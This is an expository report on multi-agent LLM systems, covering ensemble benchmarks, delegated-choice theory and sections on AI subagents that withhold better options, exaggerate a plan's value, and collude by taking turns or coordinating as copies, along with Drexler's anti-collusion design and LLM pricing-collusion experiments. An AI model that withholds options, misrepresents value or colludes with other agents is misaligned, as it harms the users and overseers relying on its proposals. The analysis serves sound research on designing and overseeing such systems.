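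A mix of planners can have much lower average quality than the best model alone, judging by results in *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Twelve models wrote complete plans for 1,109 tasks, and a judging model decided which plans were sound. GPT-5's plans were sound 74.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for Gemini 3 Pro, 64.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 19.5% for GPT-4o and 8.4% for the weakest model. Taking one plan from each of the top three models would give an average of 70.0%, 4.5 points below GPT-5 alone. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-4o would lower the average to 55.1%.

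The coverage gained by using the top three models depends on how much their failures overlap. If they failed independently, at least one plan would be right on 97% of tasks. If the other two failed wherever GPT-5 did, coverage would stay at 74.5%. Given the evidence on shared errors, coverage would probably be well below 97%. Three samples from GPT-5 would also cover more than 74.5% of tasks if its failures vary from one attempt to the next.

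### Other ways to force variety

A developer can also try to get varied options from a single model. The easiest method is to raise its temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more random. Rewording the prompt is nearly as easy. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that neither method eliminated the similarity among one model's outputs, and that the problem was worse in models trained on human preferences. Setting the temperature too high also produces more bad answers.

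Assigning each subagent an approach is a stronger way to get variety. For the database move, the executive could have one subagent plan a shutdown, another a live copy and a third a gradual move, which guarantees three kinds of plan. However, if the live copy is by far the best approach, two of the three subagents work on inferior plans and only one attempts the best one. Pan and colleagues required candidates to differ in substance and found no clear overall gain, though their experiment didn't isolate the effect of variety.

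Access to different tools or information may be the most promising source of variety, because it can make an impossible task possible and doesn't obviously lower quality. For example, a subagent that can log in to a server can check whether the server sends out its changes, while a model without access can only guess, even if it is sampled eight times. But the same access would also help a single model, so it justifies a separate subagent only when one agent can't have all the access or can't handle all the material at once.

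A single agent may overlook facts buried in long material, while separate subagents can each read a part closely. This is a reason to divide the reading, but once the facts are collected, the executive may still do best to sample several complete plans from one model.

### Comparisons at equal cost

Eight subagents use roughly eight times the computing of one, so a fair test gives the single agent as much as all eight. Tran and Kiela (2026) did this in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* by giving both setups the same number of thinking tokens, the pieces of text a model writes while reasoning before it answers. Their questions require finding several facts in sequence, such as a person, then that person's birthplace, then something about the place.

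One of their five multi-agent designs, which they call an ensemble, closely resembles best-of-n. Several workers answer independently at a higher temperature, and a judge picks one answer. Another gives four workers separate roles, two of which are to solve the question directly, and then combines their work. With 500 thinking tokens in total, the averages across four models and two sets of questions were:

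| Design | Share of answers right |
|---|---|
| One agent with the whole budget | 39.0% |
| Workers with separate roles | 36.5% |
| Ensemble with a judge | 31.0% |

The single agent performed best or statistically tied for best at every token budget above 100. At 100 tokens, none of the designs could do any useful reasoning.

When the total number of tokens is fixed, best-of-n can also lose. Splitting 500 tokens among several workers leaves each with very few to reason with, and a judge can't choose a good answer if no worker had enough tokens to produce one. The design with assigned roles did better than the ensemble, but the roles may not be the reason, because one design merged the answers and the other chose among them. We can also learn little from budgets this small about agents that work for hours.

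Tran and Kiela also argue from theory that a single agent that makes perfect use of everything it can see does at least as well as one that answers from subagents' messages. Let C be everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that subagents write from C. By the data processing inequality, a result in information theory, M can't contain more information about the right answer than C does. An agent that has C could also write the same messages itself and then use any method of answering from them.

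The argument is valid but of limited use, because real models don't read perfectly. Tran and Kiela point out that subagents may do better when the single agent makes poor use of a long or confusing text. The inequality also doesn't account for effort. Several attempts at a hard mathematics problem can help, even though the problem contains all the information needed to solve it.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. (This Kim is not the one who studied correlated errors.) They tested nine models in one single-agent design and four multi-agent designs on six kinds of task, for a total of 260 combinations. They gave every design the same maximum number of working steps and aimed for equal average token use, but set no hard limit on tokens.

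On average, the multi-agent designs performed 0.3% worse than the single agent, but results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator raised the score from 0.349 to 0.631, a gain of 80.8%. On planning in Minecraft, agents that worked without communicating scored 0.170, compared with 0.568 for the single agent, a loss of 70.0%.

The gain on the financial task came from dividing the work. One agent read news and regulation, another read company filings, a third looked at operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. In Minecraft each step depends on the one before, so little of the work could be divided. The design with independent agents differed from best-of-n because its final step only joined their outputs end to end, without voting or comparison. The experiment is therefore not direct evidence about an executive that chooses among rival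 plans.

It did produce a rule of thumb that extra agents help when a single agent succeeds on less than about 45% of tasks and hurt when it succeeds on more. The idea is plausible, because there is less to gain when the single agent is already strong. But there is little reason to trust the exact number, because it is a ratio of two regression coefficients whose numerator is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

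Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on customer service by comparing a single agent with a team made up of a coordinator, a database agent and a policy adviser. They limited how much text the team could write in each conversation, based on how much the single agent wrote without a limit. Under this limit, the team did 28 percentage points worse than the single agent on average, and 13 and 22 points worse in the two cases where the rule predicted a gain. Without the limit, the team at best matched the single agent, with 5.5 times as much text. However, the researchers report that the coordinator never saw the descriptions of the tools it was planning to use. This design fault makes the 28 points a poor estimate of what a well-built team would lose.

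Fewer experiments compare teams with repeated samples from one model. *PACE* (2026) collects results from nine studies covering 516 multi-agent configurations. On average, these configurations scored 2.6 points below the baselines in their own studies. Against stronger baselines, which included majority voting over repeated samples, eight studies had averages between 0.7 and 7.3 points below the baseline. Another study averaged 2 points above, but it did not match the amount of compute used. One study supplied 180 of the 516 configurations and had the lowest average, so the overall average depends heavily on it.

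Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), as reported by Yang and Shi, found that automatically designed teams mostly did worse than a vote among five samples, at up to ten times the cost. This is a fairer test than comparing a team with one attempt by a single agent, which might do better with a few more attempts. For example, in *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), GPT-5 mini scored 0.296 alone and 0.341, 0.348 and 0.315 in teams of increasing size, while token use rose. Of the tasks the lone agent solved at least once, it solved only 42% in every run. Another run could change the result on the other 58%, so running the agent several times and choosing well among its answers might have matched the teams.

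### When separate subagents are the better choice

For a fixed number of attempts, the best source of the next one is the proposer most likely to succeed where all the earlier attempts failed:

```
gain in coverage = average over tasks of
    (chance that all earlier attempts failed)
    × (chance that the new attempt succeeds)
```

Suppose the executive can use either model A or the weak model that solves every task with probability 0.1. A first attempt by A adds 0.25 to coverage, while one by the weak model adds only 0.10. After two attempts by A, a third by either model adds about 0.06. After three attempts by A, a fourth by A would add 0.03, while one by the weak model would add nearly 0.06. If both models cost the same, the executive should start with A and switch to the weak model at the third or fourth attempt. If the weak model is cheaper, the executive should switch earlier.

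This calculation considers only coverage, so it suits tasks where the executive can test each option, as it often can with code. If the executive has to judge options by reading them, a weak proposer's wrong answers can do more harm than its rare correct answers do good, because a system can easily lose correct answers that its agents have produced, as Ji and colleagues found. A larger n also gives the executive more chances to choose an option that only looks good.

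At equal cost, sampling the best available model several times is the better default, provided each attempt has enough tokens to reason. Giving the same model several different roles is unlikely to work better. Separate subagents have the advantage when they are about equally good, fail on different tasks, and produce answers that can be reliably checked, or when they have information the best model can't get. They also make sense when nobody knows which model suits the task, though a small trial may be a cheaper way to find out.

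A company can run such a trial on tasks it has already completed. It would compare eight samples from its best model with four from that model and four from another, at the same total cost, and record both coverage and the accuracy of the chosen option. If coverage rises and accuracy doesn't, the second model has supplied good options that the executive does not choose.

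## When subagents offer the options they prefer

An executive agent chooses only among the options it receives, so it can rank them all correctly and still choose a poor one. In the previous section, good options were missing because no subagent had thought of them. A subagent may also find a good option but withhold it because it prefers another.

Here, an option's value to a subagent means how well the option serves whatever goal the subagent's training or instructions have given it. A subagent can therefore prefer some options to others without anything like human greed. If a software company trains a subagent to promote the company's services, the subagent will tend to propose plans that use them. If a developer rewards a subagent for finishing quickly, the subagent will tend to propose short jobs.

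### Control of the list

Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed this kind of power in a 1978 study of public budgets that need voters' approval. An official, the agenda setter, proposes a budget, and the voters either accept it or get a fallback amount. Suppose the typical voter wants to spend 100, dislikes a budget more the further it is from 100 in either direction, and faces a fallback of 70. That voter will accept anything up to 130, so an official who wants to spend as much as possible can propose slightly less than 130 and win without the voter making a mistake. With a fallback of 40, the official could get nearly 160.

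An executive's fallback is what happens if it rejects every option. It can turn down a mediocre plan when there is time for another round of proposals, but if the old database server shuts down tonight, it has to take almost any plan that works.

### One subagent and a threshold

In the economic model of delegated choice, a principal picks among options that a self-interested agent proposes. The principal cannot pay the agent to behave better and can only announce in advance which proposals it will accept. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025) traces the model to Bengt Holmström, who found in the 1970s that the principal should allow more freedom to an agent whose preferences are closer to its own. In 2010, Armstrong and Vickers adapted the model to a choice among separate projects, which is more like an executive choosing among plans.

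Suppose a software vendor supplies the subagent that plans the database move, and the subagent knows three workable plans.

| Option | Plan | Value to the executive | Value to the subagent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Use tools the company already has | 10 | 1 |
| B | Rent the vendor's copying service for a month | 6 | 5 |
| C | Take out a permanent subscription | 2 | 9 |

If the executive accepts anything better than nothing, the subagent offers C. The executive can do better by announcing a threshold. If it refuses everything worth less than 5, the subagent offers B, its favourite among the plans that would pass. With a threshold of 8, the subagent has to offer A. With a threshold above 10, no plan passes and both sides get nothing.

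A threshold of 8 is the best of these only if A exists, and the executive can't see the subagent's list. Suppose half the time the company's own tools can't do the job, which leaves only B and C. With a threshold of 8, the executive then gets 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 5. With a threshold of 5, it always gets 6. If it could see every plan, it would average 8.

Subagents also have to believe that the executive will enforce the threshold. Once a subagent has proposed C, refusing it leaves the executive with 0 instead of 2, so an executive that reconsiders each case will accept it. A subagent that expects this can ignore the threshold. Software may have an advantage over a human manager, because a developer can put the threshold in ordinary code that the executive's model cannot change. This works less well if the user lowers the threshold whenever no option passes.

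### How much one subagent can cost the executive

Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, proved that a suitable threshold always gives the executive at least half the expected value it could get by seeing every option itself, however badly the subagent's preferences fit its own. In their main model, the subagent examines a fixed number of options, whose values are drawn independently from the same distribution, and proposes one. The executive needs to know the number of options and how their values to itself are distributed, but nothing about the subagent's preferences.

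The guarantee relies on a connection to the prophet inequality, a result about a gambler who sees prizes one at a time and must take or give up each one immediately. By taking the first prize that meets a well-chosen threshold, the gambler gets, on average, at least half of what a prophet who foresaw every prize would get. A standard proof of this result also works for delegation. Let V be the expected value of the best option, set the threshold at V/2, and let p be the chance that at least one option reaches it.

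1. Whenever some option passes, the executive gets at least V/2. This contributes p × V/2.
2. When exactly one option passes, the subagent has to offer it, so the executive also gets the excess above V/2. For any given option, the chance that no other option passes is at least 1 − p.
3. The best option can't be worth more than V/2 plus the excesses of all the options together. The average excesses therefore add up to at least V − V/2, or V/2.

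```
executive's average ≥ p × V/2 + (1 − p) × V/2 = V/2
```

When the options can have different distributions, no threshold can guarantee the executive more than half of what it would average if it saw every option. Suppose the subagent always has a safe plan worth 1 to the executive and, one time in a hundred, also has a long shot worth 100. The subagent prefers the safe plan. An executive that saw both would average 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99. If the executive accepts the safe plan, the subagent always offers it, and the executive gets 1. If the executive refuses the safe plan, it gets 100 one time in a hundred, which also averages 1. Bechtel and Dughmi (2020) found in *Delegated Stochastic Probing* that accepting some proposals only with a certain probability helps in some cases but doesn't improve on one half in the worst case.

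Most cases are much better than that. If 100 options have values drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, at least one passes a threshold of 0.95 in 99.4% of cases. The value of the executive's choice therefore averages at least 0.94, compared with 0.99 for the best option.

The guarantee also rises to about 63% of the ideal if the options' values to the executive are unrelated to their values to the subagent. It reaches about 74.5% if the executive can also see how much the subagent would gain from its proposal. In that case, Kleinberg and Kleinberg let the threshold rise with the subagent's gain, so a proposal that is very good for the subagent must also be very good for the executive to be accepted.

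Some jobs call for a set of options, such as several security measures that together fit a budget. In *Improved Downward-Closed Delegation Bounds* (November 2026), Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues study a single agent that proposes such sets. They assume that dropping an item from a permitted set always leaves a permitted set, as it does with a budget. They prove that the principal can secure more than 29/70 (about 41%) of the ideal, whereas the best earlier guarantee was about 11%. They also show that no rule can guarantee as much as 48.105%, so choosing sets is slightly harder than choosing one option. A simple threshold on the set's total value secures 30%.

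### A rival who knows the options

A subagent from a second vendor now joins the first, with two plans of its own. Plan D is worth 7 to the executive and 2 to the new subagent, and plan E is worth 3 to the executive and 8 to the new subagent. The executive sets no threshold and chooses the plan worth most to it among those it receives. A subagent whose plan isn't chosen gets nothing, and each subagent knows the other's plans.

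Subagent 1 would like to offer C, but E beats it. B beats E, but subagent 2 would then switch to D and gain 2 instead of nothing. To be sure of winning, subagent 1 has to offer a plan worth more than 7 to the executive, and only A is. It therefore offers A, its least favourite plan, and the executive gets 10. This is the outcome in every equilibrium of the example, meaning every combination of offers in which neither subagent could do better by changing its own offer.

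*Delegating to Multiple Agents* (Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin, 2023) proves a general version. The executive gets at least the second-highest value among the subagents' best options, where each subagent's best option is the one worth most to the executive. In the example, this guarantees the executive only 7. It got 10 because subagent 1 had no option that would give the executive between 7 and 10. If subagent 1 also had a plan F worth 7.5 to the executive and 4 to itself, it would offer F, and the executive would get 7.5.

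Adding a threshold can recover some of the difference. Let X₁ be the best option overall, X₂ the best option of the second-best subagent, and τ the threshold. The executive gets at least

```
X₂   if X₂ ≥ τ
τ    if X₁ ≥ τ > X₂
0    if X₁ < τ
```

With F on the list, a threshold of 8 guarantees at least 8 and yields A, which is worth 10. Setting the threshold too high carries the same risk as with one subagent.

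The result holds only when the subagents are of similar strength. If subagent 2 had nothing worth more than 1, subagent 1 could safely go back to offering C. When one subagent's options are all better than everyone else's, it is as if the executive were dealing with that subagent alone, and Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that without a threshold the executive can then lose almost everything. If the subagents draw equally many options from the same distribution, the average loss is at most half the full range of values with two subagents, and at most about 37% of it with many. The executive should break ties by a fixed rule, because breaking them at random gives each tied subagent some chance of winning with a poor offer.

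Hajiaghayi and colleagues proved that the executive loses nothing by limiting each subagent to one proposal, as long as it announces the right rule for what it will accept. If subagent 1 had to offer two distinct plans, it would offer B and C, and the executive would pick B. A threshold of 5 produces the same result with only one proposal. Subagent 1 could also get around a demand for two plans by offering C twice with trivial differences.

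### Rivals who can't see each other's options

Subagents in current tools often work separately from the same brief, so each has to guess what options it will compete with. Suppose subagent 1 knows that A always wins, and estimates that B would win 50% of the time and C 20%. Its expected gains are 1 from A, 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 from B, and 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 from C, so it offers B. If C's chance of winning were 30%, the expected gain from C would be 2.7, and subagent 1 would offer C. Bidders in a sealed auction reason the same way when they bid less than an item is worth to them and accept some risk of losing.

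The result can be very bad for the executive. Hajiaghayi and colleagues constructed a case in which every agent proposes its worst option for the principal and no agent would gain by changing its own proposal. The agents are equally strong, but their interests strongly conflict with the principal's, so the better an option is for the principal, the less the agent gains from it.

A simplified case shows why no subagent changes its offer. Three identical subagents can each offer one of two plans. The first is worth 9 to the subagent that offers it and little to the executive. The second is worth only 1 to the subagent but would certainly be chosen. If all three offer the first plan, each has a one-third chance of being chosen, for an expected gain of 3, so switching to the second plan would lower a subagent's expected gain to 1. A subagent would switch if it could tell that its first plan was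 about to lose, but none has that information.

The table shows how much the subagents' knowledge and the threshold matter when three subagents have 100 options each, with values to the executive spread evenly between 0 and 1. The figures follow from the theorems.

| Situation | Executive's average |
|---|---|
| It sees all 300 options itself | 0.997 |
| No threshold; subagents know each other's options | at least 0.991 |
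| No threshold; subagents don't know each other's options | can fall to 0.018 |
| Threshold of 0.98, whatever the subagents know | at least 0.977 |

The threshold protects the executive because an offer below 0.98 cannot win, however little the subagents know about one another. At least one of the 300 options reaches 0.98 about 99.8% of the time, and the subagent that holds it has a reason to offer something that passes. But setting the threshold at 0.98 requires knowing how good the options are likely to be. An executive without that knowledge has to rely on competition between the subagents, which can fail if they are guessing about one another.

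The outlook for the executive is better when the subagents' interests are unrelated to its own than when they are opposed, though the proven result is weak. Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that when interests are unrelated, it is an approximate equilibrium for every agent to offer whichever of its options is best for the executive. With many agents, "approximate" means that an agent might still gain up to 0.39, on a scale from 0 to 1, by offering something else, and an agent that pursues its own goal at all would surely take a gain of that size.

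For an executive that does know the distributions, Hajiaghayi and Shin report a stronger result, published by Bechtel and Dughmi in 2025. If the agents have equally promising sets of options, the executive's share of the ideal approaches 100% as the number of agents grows, even though the agents can't see one another's options.

### Emergent alignment via competition

The subagents in these models care only about winning, but a subagent might instead care about the final outcome, regardless of whose proposal is chosen. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies advisers of this kind. A user who doesn't know some relevant fact about the world consults several AI advisers that know more, then chooses an action. Each adviser has its own preferences about what the user does. The strategic players are mainly the companies that build the advisers, though the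 paper also allows for AI systems in that role.

None of the advisers has to share the user's goals. The main condition is that some weighted average of the advisers' preferences comes close to the user's own. Let u(a, y) be the user's value for action a when the unknown fact is y, and Uᵢ(a, y) the value to adviser i. There must be weights wᵢ, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

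```
| w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε
```

for every action and every fact. Geometrically, the user's preferences lie within ε of the convex hull of the advisers' preferences, which is the set of all their weighted averages, apart from a constant shift. The user doesn't need to know the weights.

The paper's example is a doctor who consults AI models built or sponsored by drug companies. Each model rates drugs by how much they help the patient but also favours its own company's drug. Suppose drug X benefits the patient by 8 points and drug Y by 5, and each model adds 6 points for its own company's drug.

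| | Drug X | Drug Y |
|---|---|---|
| Good to the patient | 8 | 5 |
| Model from the maker of X | 14 | 5 |
| Model from the maker of Y | 8 | 11 |
| Average of the two models | 11 | 8 |

The average is 3 points above the patient's benefit in both columns, so it matches the doctor's goal up to a constant, even though the model from the maker of Y prefers the worse drug. This match depends on every maker having a model. Suppose a third drug, Z, benefits the patient by 7 points and its maker has no model. The average for Z is then 7, which is below the average for Y, and no set of weights fits all three drugs exactly.

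Collina and colleagues prove three results about the user's outcome in equilibrium, where no adviser could gain by changing its way of giving advice.

1. If a perfectly aligned adviser could lead the user to the best action, then the user does almost as well with the misaligned advisers. The loss is at most 2ε.
2. A similar guarantee holds if an aligned adviser could only teach the user roughly how good each action is. The user must report its beliefs honestly and choose actions with probabilities that rise smoothly with their estimated value.
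3. If the user tests all the advisers beforehand and then relies only on the best one, the loss is again at most 2ε, with no further assumption about what an aligned adviser could teach.

To see why the first result holds, suppose the doctor ends up prescribing Y. If either model switched to completely honest advice, the doctor would prescribe X instead. The patient would gain 3 points, and the models' average gain would also be 3, because the average of their interests matches the patient's. At least one model must therefore gain from being honest, and here it is the one from the maker of X, which gains 9. So prescribing Y is not an equilibrium.

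The second result is mathematically sound but impractical. With just two actions, an exact match (ε = 0), and values between 0 and 1, the paper's formula requires more than 10¹⁹ rounds of conversation to guarantee that the user loses no more than 0.5. Real conversations might do much better than this worst case, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it. The third result is the most useful for a company picking a subagent, because testing several and keeping the best is already common practice.

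### What happens when advisers ignore each other

A single adviser with the wrong goal can be almost worthless, even if the user could never catch it making a false statement. Suppose 30% of plans are sound, and the adviser's goal is to get the executive to accept as many plans as possible. It recommends every sound plan and three in seven of the unsound ones. Half of the recommended plans are then sound, so the executive does no worse by accepting them than by rejecting them. If it accepts them, it judges 70% of plans correctly, the same as if it had rejected every plan.

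*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) generalises this to many yes-or-no questions, with an adviser that wants as many yes answers as possible. The user gains nothing from the advice if the questions are unrelated, and gets at most 1.5 times as many right as without advice if they are related.

Adding a second adviser with the opposite bias doesn't help if each behaves as though it were the only one. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a judge, a prosecutor who wants convictions and a defence lawyer who wants acquittals. Two thirds of defendants are guilty, and the judge gets 2 points for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge with no information will convict everyone. The defence lawyer labels all the innocent defendants and half the guilty ones "innocent", which is as many guilty defendants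 as the label can include if the judge is still to acquit everyone who has it. The judge averages 5/3 points, the same as for convicting everyone, even though the two lawyers' interests add up to the judge's. If each lawyer took the other into account, the judge would get the full 2 points in equilibrium.

So the executive needs subagents that have different biases and also respond to competition from each other. A subagent that starts with only a brief may not know it has rivals, in which case the executive would have to tell it.

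### The experiments

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mixture of models can match a person's preferences better than any single model can. For 1,000 short ethical scenarios, they used one prompted model's ratings in place of a user's and produced 100 other raters by rewording the prompt. The best weighted mixture had about 52% less squared error than the best single rater. For films, they tried to match the average ratings of real viewers, and the reduction was 71% to 75%, depending on how they restricted the weights. A plain average of the raters did worse on films than the best single rater. The results were similar for raters with quite different prompts, such as a utilitarian philosopher, a legal analyst or an action-film fan. They were also similar when the researchers compared nine language models' answers to American opinion polls with those of individual people.

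These results support the idea behind the convex-hull condition, but they don't show that the condition holds. The theorems limit the largest error over all actions and facts (or at least over those that could arise in equilibrium), whereas the experiments measured average error. A mixture could fit most films well but be badly wrong about the one that matters.

A second set of experiments tested the case where the user tests the advisers and picks one, using calculations on small tables of preferences with up to six advisers. The user always did at least as well as the theory predicted and often better. In most cases, going from one adviser to two significantly improved the user's result. In these calculations, each adviser could send only one message and the user had no information of its own.

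No language model in these experiments held several options and decided which ones to show. The prompted models rated every item they received, and the advisers in the second set were rows of numbers. The work on delegated choice is entirely mathematical, so the case for thresholds and competition rests on theory, which doesn't settle how language-model subagents would respond to them. A model with no stake in being chosen might offer A straight away, while one that habitually recommends its maker's products might offer C whatever the threshold, because it doesn't calculate what will pass.

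### Shared biases

Competition between subagents can't remove a bias they all share. If every vendor's subagent favours plans that use more computing, any weighted average of their preferences will too. Subagents built on the same model are the clearest case, because they probably have the same biases.

Collina and colleagues suggest that the convex-hull condition could arise by chance if every developer tries to match the user's goals and errs in a random direction. With enough models, the errors average out. For 10 actions and 10 possible facts, their formula requires 415 models with independent errors to get within 0.1 of the user's values with 95% confidence. The previous section's evidence that models make the same mistakes casts doubt on that independence, at least for factual questions. Opposed commercial interests seem a more reliable source of balance than random error, because one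 company's gain from a sale is often its rival's loss.

Subagents can also escape the pressure by cooperating. If the two vendors' subagents agreed to take turns offering C and E, both would gain and the executive would be worse off.

### Whether the executive can check an option's value

The delegation theorems mostly assume that the executive can tell what an option is worth once it receives it. If it can't, both remedies can backfire. Subagent 1 could offer C with a description that makes it look worth 10. C would then pass a threshold of 8 and beat D, and competition would reward whichever subagent exaggerated more.

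Bechtel and Dughmi explicitly assume that if the agent misreports a value, the principal detects it and both sides get nothing. They think this is natural in many settings because a proposal often comes with evidence that is easy to check, such as a job applicant's CV or a detailed analysis of a merger. The assumption suits finished code better than a written plan, which even a careful executive can misjudge.

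The guarantees become much weaker when checking is impossible or expensive. Hajiaghayi and Shin describe 2024 work by Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart on a principal that can't base its decision on a proposal's value and can only decide beforehand which options to allow. In this setting, no rule can guarantee the principal a fixed share of what it could get by seeing everything. The best rule is also hard to compute, though a simpler one achieves a third as much. In a 2025 model, the principal can pay to inspect proposals, and the agent may lie when inspection is unlikely. The principal can't be guaranteed a fixed share in that model either.

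An executive can reduce the problem by asking for options it can test, such as migration scripts to try on a copy of the database. Subagent 1 could still leave A out, but it could no longer convince the executive that C is a 10, and the threshold and the rival would work as intended. But the test would have to measure what makes C bad. A trial run would reveal a long interruption, for example, but not the cost of a permanent subscription.

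## Collusion among subagents

Competition protects the executive only while the subagents don't collude. If the two software vendors' subagents sometimes let each other win, both can serve their own goals with plans that are poor for the executive.

Subagents can reach this outcome in three ways. They can agree explicitly, by exchanging messages about who will offer what. If they meet repeatedly, they can cooperate tacitly, each holding back now to avoid open competition later. Copies of one model can also behave identically without communicating or remembering anything, because they tend to make the same choice when given the same brief. The harm to the executive is similar in each case, but the remedies differ. Reading the subagents' messages can expose an explicit agreement but not a tacit one, and erasing their memories doesn't stop copies from making the same choice.

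### Taking turns

The two subagents have the same plans as before:

| Plan | Offered by | Value to the executive | Value to the subagent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Subagent 1 | 10 | 1 |
| B | Subagent 1 | 6 | 5 |
| C | Subagent 1 | 2 | 9 |
| D | Subagent 2 | 7 | 2 |
| E | Subagent 2 | 3 | 8 |

Suppose the two subagents compete for a job like this every month. If they compete properly, A wins each time, so the executive gets 10, subagent 1 gets 1 and subagent 2 gets nothing. If they take turns winning with C and E, the executive's average falls to (2 + 3) / 2 = 2.5. Subagent 1 can offer C every month, since C loses to E anyway. In subagent 1's months, subagent 2 has to offer nothing or something useless, because both D and E would beat C.

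No contract binds two colluding subagents, so their collusion lasts only if each gains more by keeping to the arrangement than by breaking it. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight a subagent gives to the next round relative to the current one, taking into account the chance that there will be a next round. Under what economists call a grim trigger strategy, if either subagent breaks the arrangement, both return to competing permanently.

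Subagent 2 is tempted in subagent 1's months, when it could offer E and win at once:

```
keep:   0 + 8δ + 0 + 8δ³ + …  =  8δ / (1 − δ²)
break:  8 + 0 + 0 + 0 + …     =  8

keep ≥ break   when   δ² + δ ≥ 1,   so   δ ≥ (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.62
```

Subagent 1 is tempted in subagent 2's months. B would beat E and bring it 5 at once, followed by 1 a month from competition:

```
keep:   9δ / (1 − δ²)
break:  5 + δ / (1 − δ)

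keep ≥ break   when   4δ² + 8δ − 5 ≥ 0,   so   δ ≥ 0.5
```

Neither subagent has a reason to break the arrangement in its own months, when it already wins with its favourite plan. The arrangement therefore holds if both have a discount factor of at least about 0.62. An executive could prevent it by replacing the pair with probability 0.4 after each job, which would keep the discount factor at or below 0.6. Announcing the number of jobs in advance should also work in theory. Both subagents would compete on the last job because nobody could punish a break afterwards. That removes the punishment for a break on the job before, and so on back to the first.

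Subagents without memory can't sustain this arrangement. If neither can react to earlier rounds, the future is worth the same amount F to subagent 2 whatever it does today. Keeping to the arrangement gives it 0 + δF and breaking it gives 8 + δF, so breaking it is better for any δ. The subagents could use a calendar to keep track of whose turn it is, but not to detect whether the other had cheated. Both need memory, since each has to be able to punish the other for cheating.

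However, this memory can be outside the model, for example in a project log that lists past winners or in notes that a subagent leaves for its next run.

Larger groups find it harder to take turns because each member waits longer to win. If a member that breaks the arrangement always gets its full prize once and nothing afterwards, turn-taking among n members requires δⁿ⁻¹ + δⁿ ≥ 1, where δ is the discount factor. The minimum δ rises from 0.62 for two members to 0.75 for three and 0.86 for five.

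### Copies that never communicate

Suppose both proposers are copies of subagent 1, each with plans A, B and C, and they meet only once. The executive breaks ties at random. If both offer C, each expects 9 × 0.5 = 4.5. A copy that takes the other's offer as fixed would do better by offering B, which the executive prefers to C and which brings the copy 5. This rules out both offering C, so the executive gets at least 6.

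But a copy might assume that the other will offer whatever it offers. It then compares 4.5 for C with 2.5 for B and 0.5 for A, and offers C. The executive gets 2, even though the copies exchanged no messages and would not interact again. The same would happen if training had given the model a habit of offering C, without any such reasoning.

Much simpler programs have produced a similar result. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) simulated pairs of sellers with identical goods, where all demand goes to the lower price. This resembles an executive that picks one winner. When both sellers used UCB, a standard learning rule that learns only from its own profit, prices stayed at 0.93 on a scale from cost (0) to the highest allowed price (1). Prices were competitive after ten million periods in five of UCB's six pairings with other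 learning rules. Two UCB sellers probably keep prices high because they try the same prices at the same time, so neither learns how much it would earn by undercutting the other.

### An executive that favours its own kind

The executive can also be a copy of one of the subagents. It may then share that subagent's goal, or overrate that subagent's plans because it would have written and argued them the same way.

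Even a small bias can cause a larger loss. Suppose the executive adds 1.5 points to any plan from subagent 1. B now scores 7.5 and beats D, so subagent 1 no longer has to offer A. The user gets a plan worth 6 instead of 10, a loss of 4 points. This happens because the bias weakens competition between the subagents, and it would happen even if the executive never made an obviously unfair choice between two plans.

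Goel and colleagues found that models used as judges tend to give higher scores to models similar to themselves. This favouritism in scoring doesn't show that a model would knowingly protect a copy that was harming the user.

### Drexler's argument

Drexler argued in 2019 that designers can readily prevent collusion among question-answering AI systems, even very capable ones, and can therefore use them on problems including AI safety. He later restated the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, where he looked for conditions under which collusion would be a losing strategy even for a purely self-interested AI.

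The argument relies on the designer's control over the conditions. Collusion needs every participant to go along, so the designer can

- use different models, which are less likely to settle on the same scheme
- give them no memory of earlier rounds, which removes the threat of punishment
- isolate them from one another, which rules out explicit agreements
- reward any system that exposes the others.

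Having more subagents also makes a scheme more likely to be exposed. If each of ten subagents would independently expose it with probability 0.2, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

The main reply is that the subagents may not act independently. If all ten are copies that make the same choice, the chance of exposure is still 20%. Buying models from ten companies may not restore independence, since different developers' models often make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes don't prove that models share aims, but they make independence a poor default assumption. Critics accept that a set of AI systems could exist in which one betrays the rest, but doubt that current training methods would produce such a set.

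A second reply is that the protection comes from a large and varied group under well-designed conditions, so it is much weaker for two subagents that can settle into a pattern.

In practice, Drexler and his critics disagree about how closely a designer can approach his conditions, and whether those conditions are enough when the systems resemble one another. The repeated-game calculation supports Drexler's position on memory, but the example of the copies supports his critics.

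### Pricing experiments

Most of the experimental evidence comes from simulated markets, where high prices correspond to poor plans and customers to the executive. The best-known study is *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in which two separate GPT-4 agents each set prices for one of two firms over 300 periods. The agents had instructions to maximise long-run profit but none to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices.

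The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. Both led to prices above the competitive level, at which neither firm could gain in a single period by changing its price. The version that warned against actions that undermine profitability brought total profits close to those of a monopoly. The other version, which mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, led to lower prices. The general result also held with the much newer GPT-5.2.

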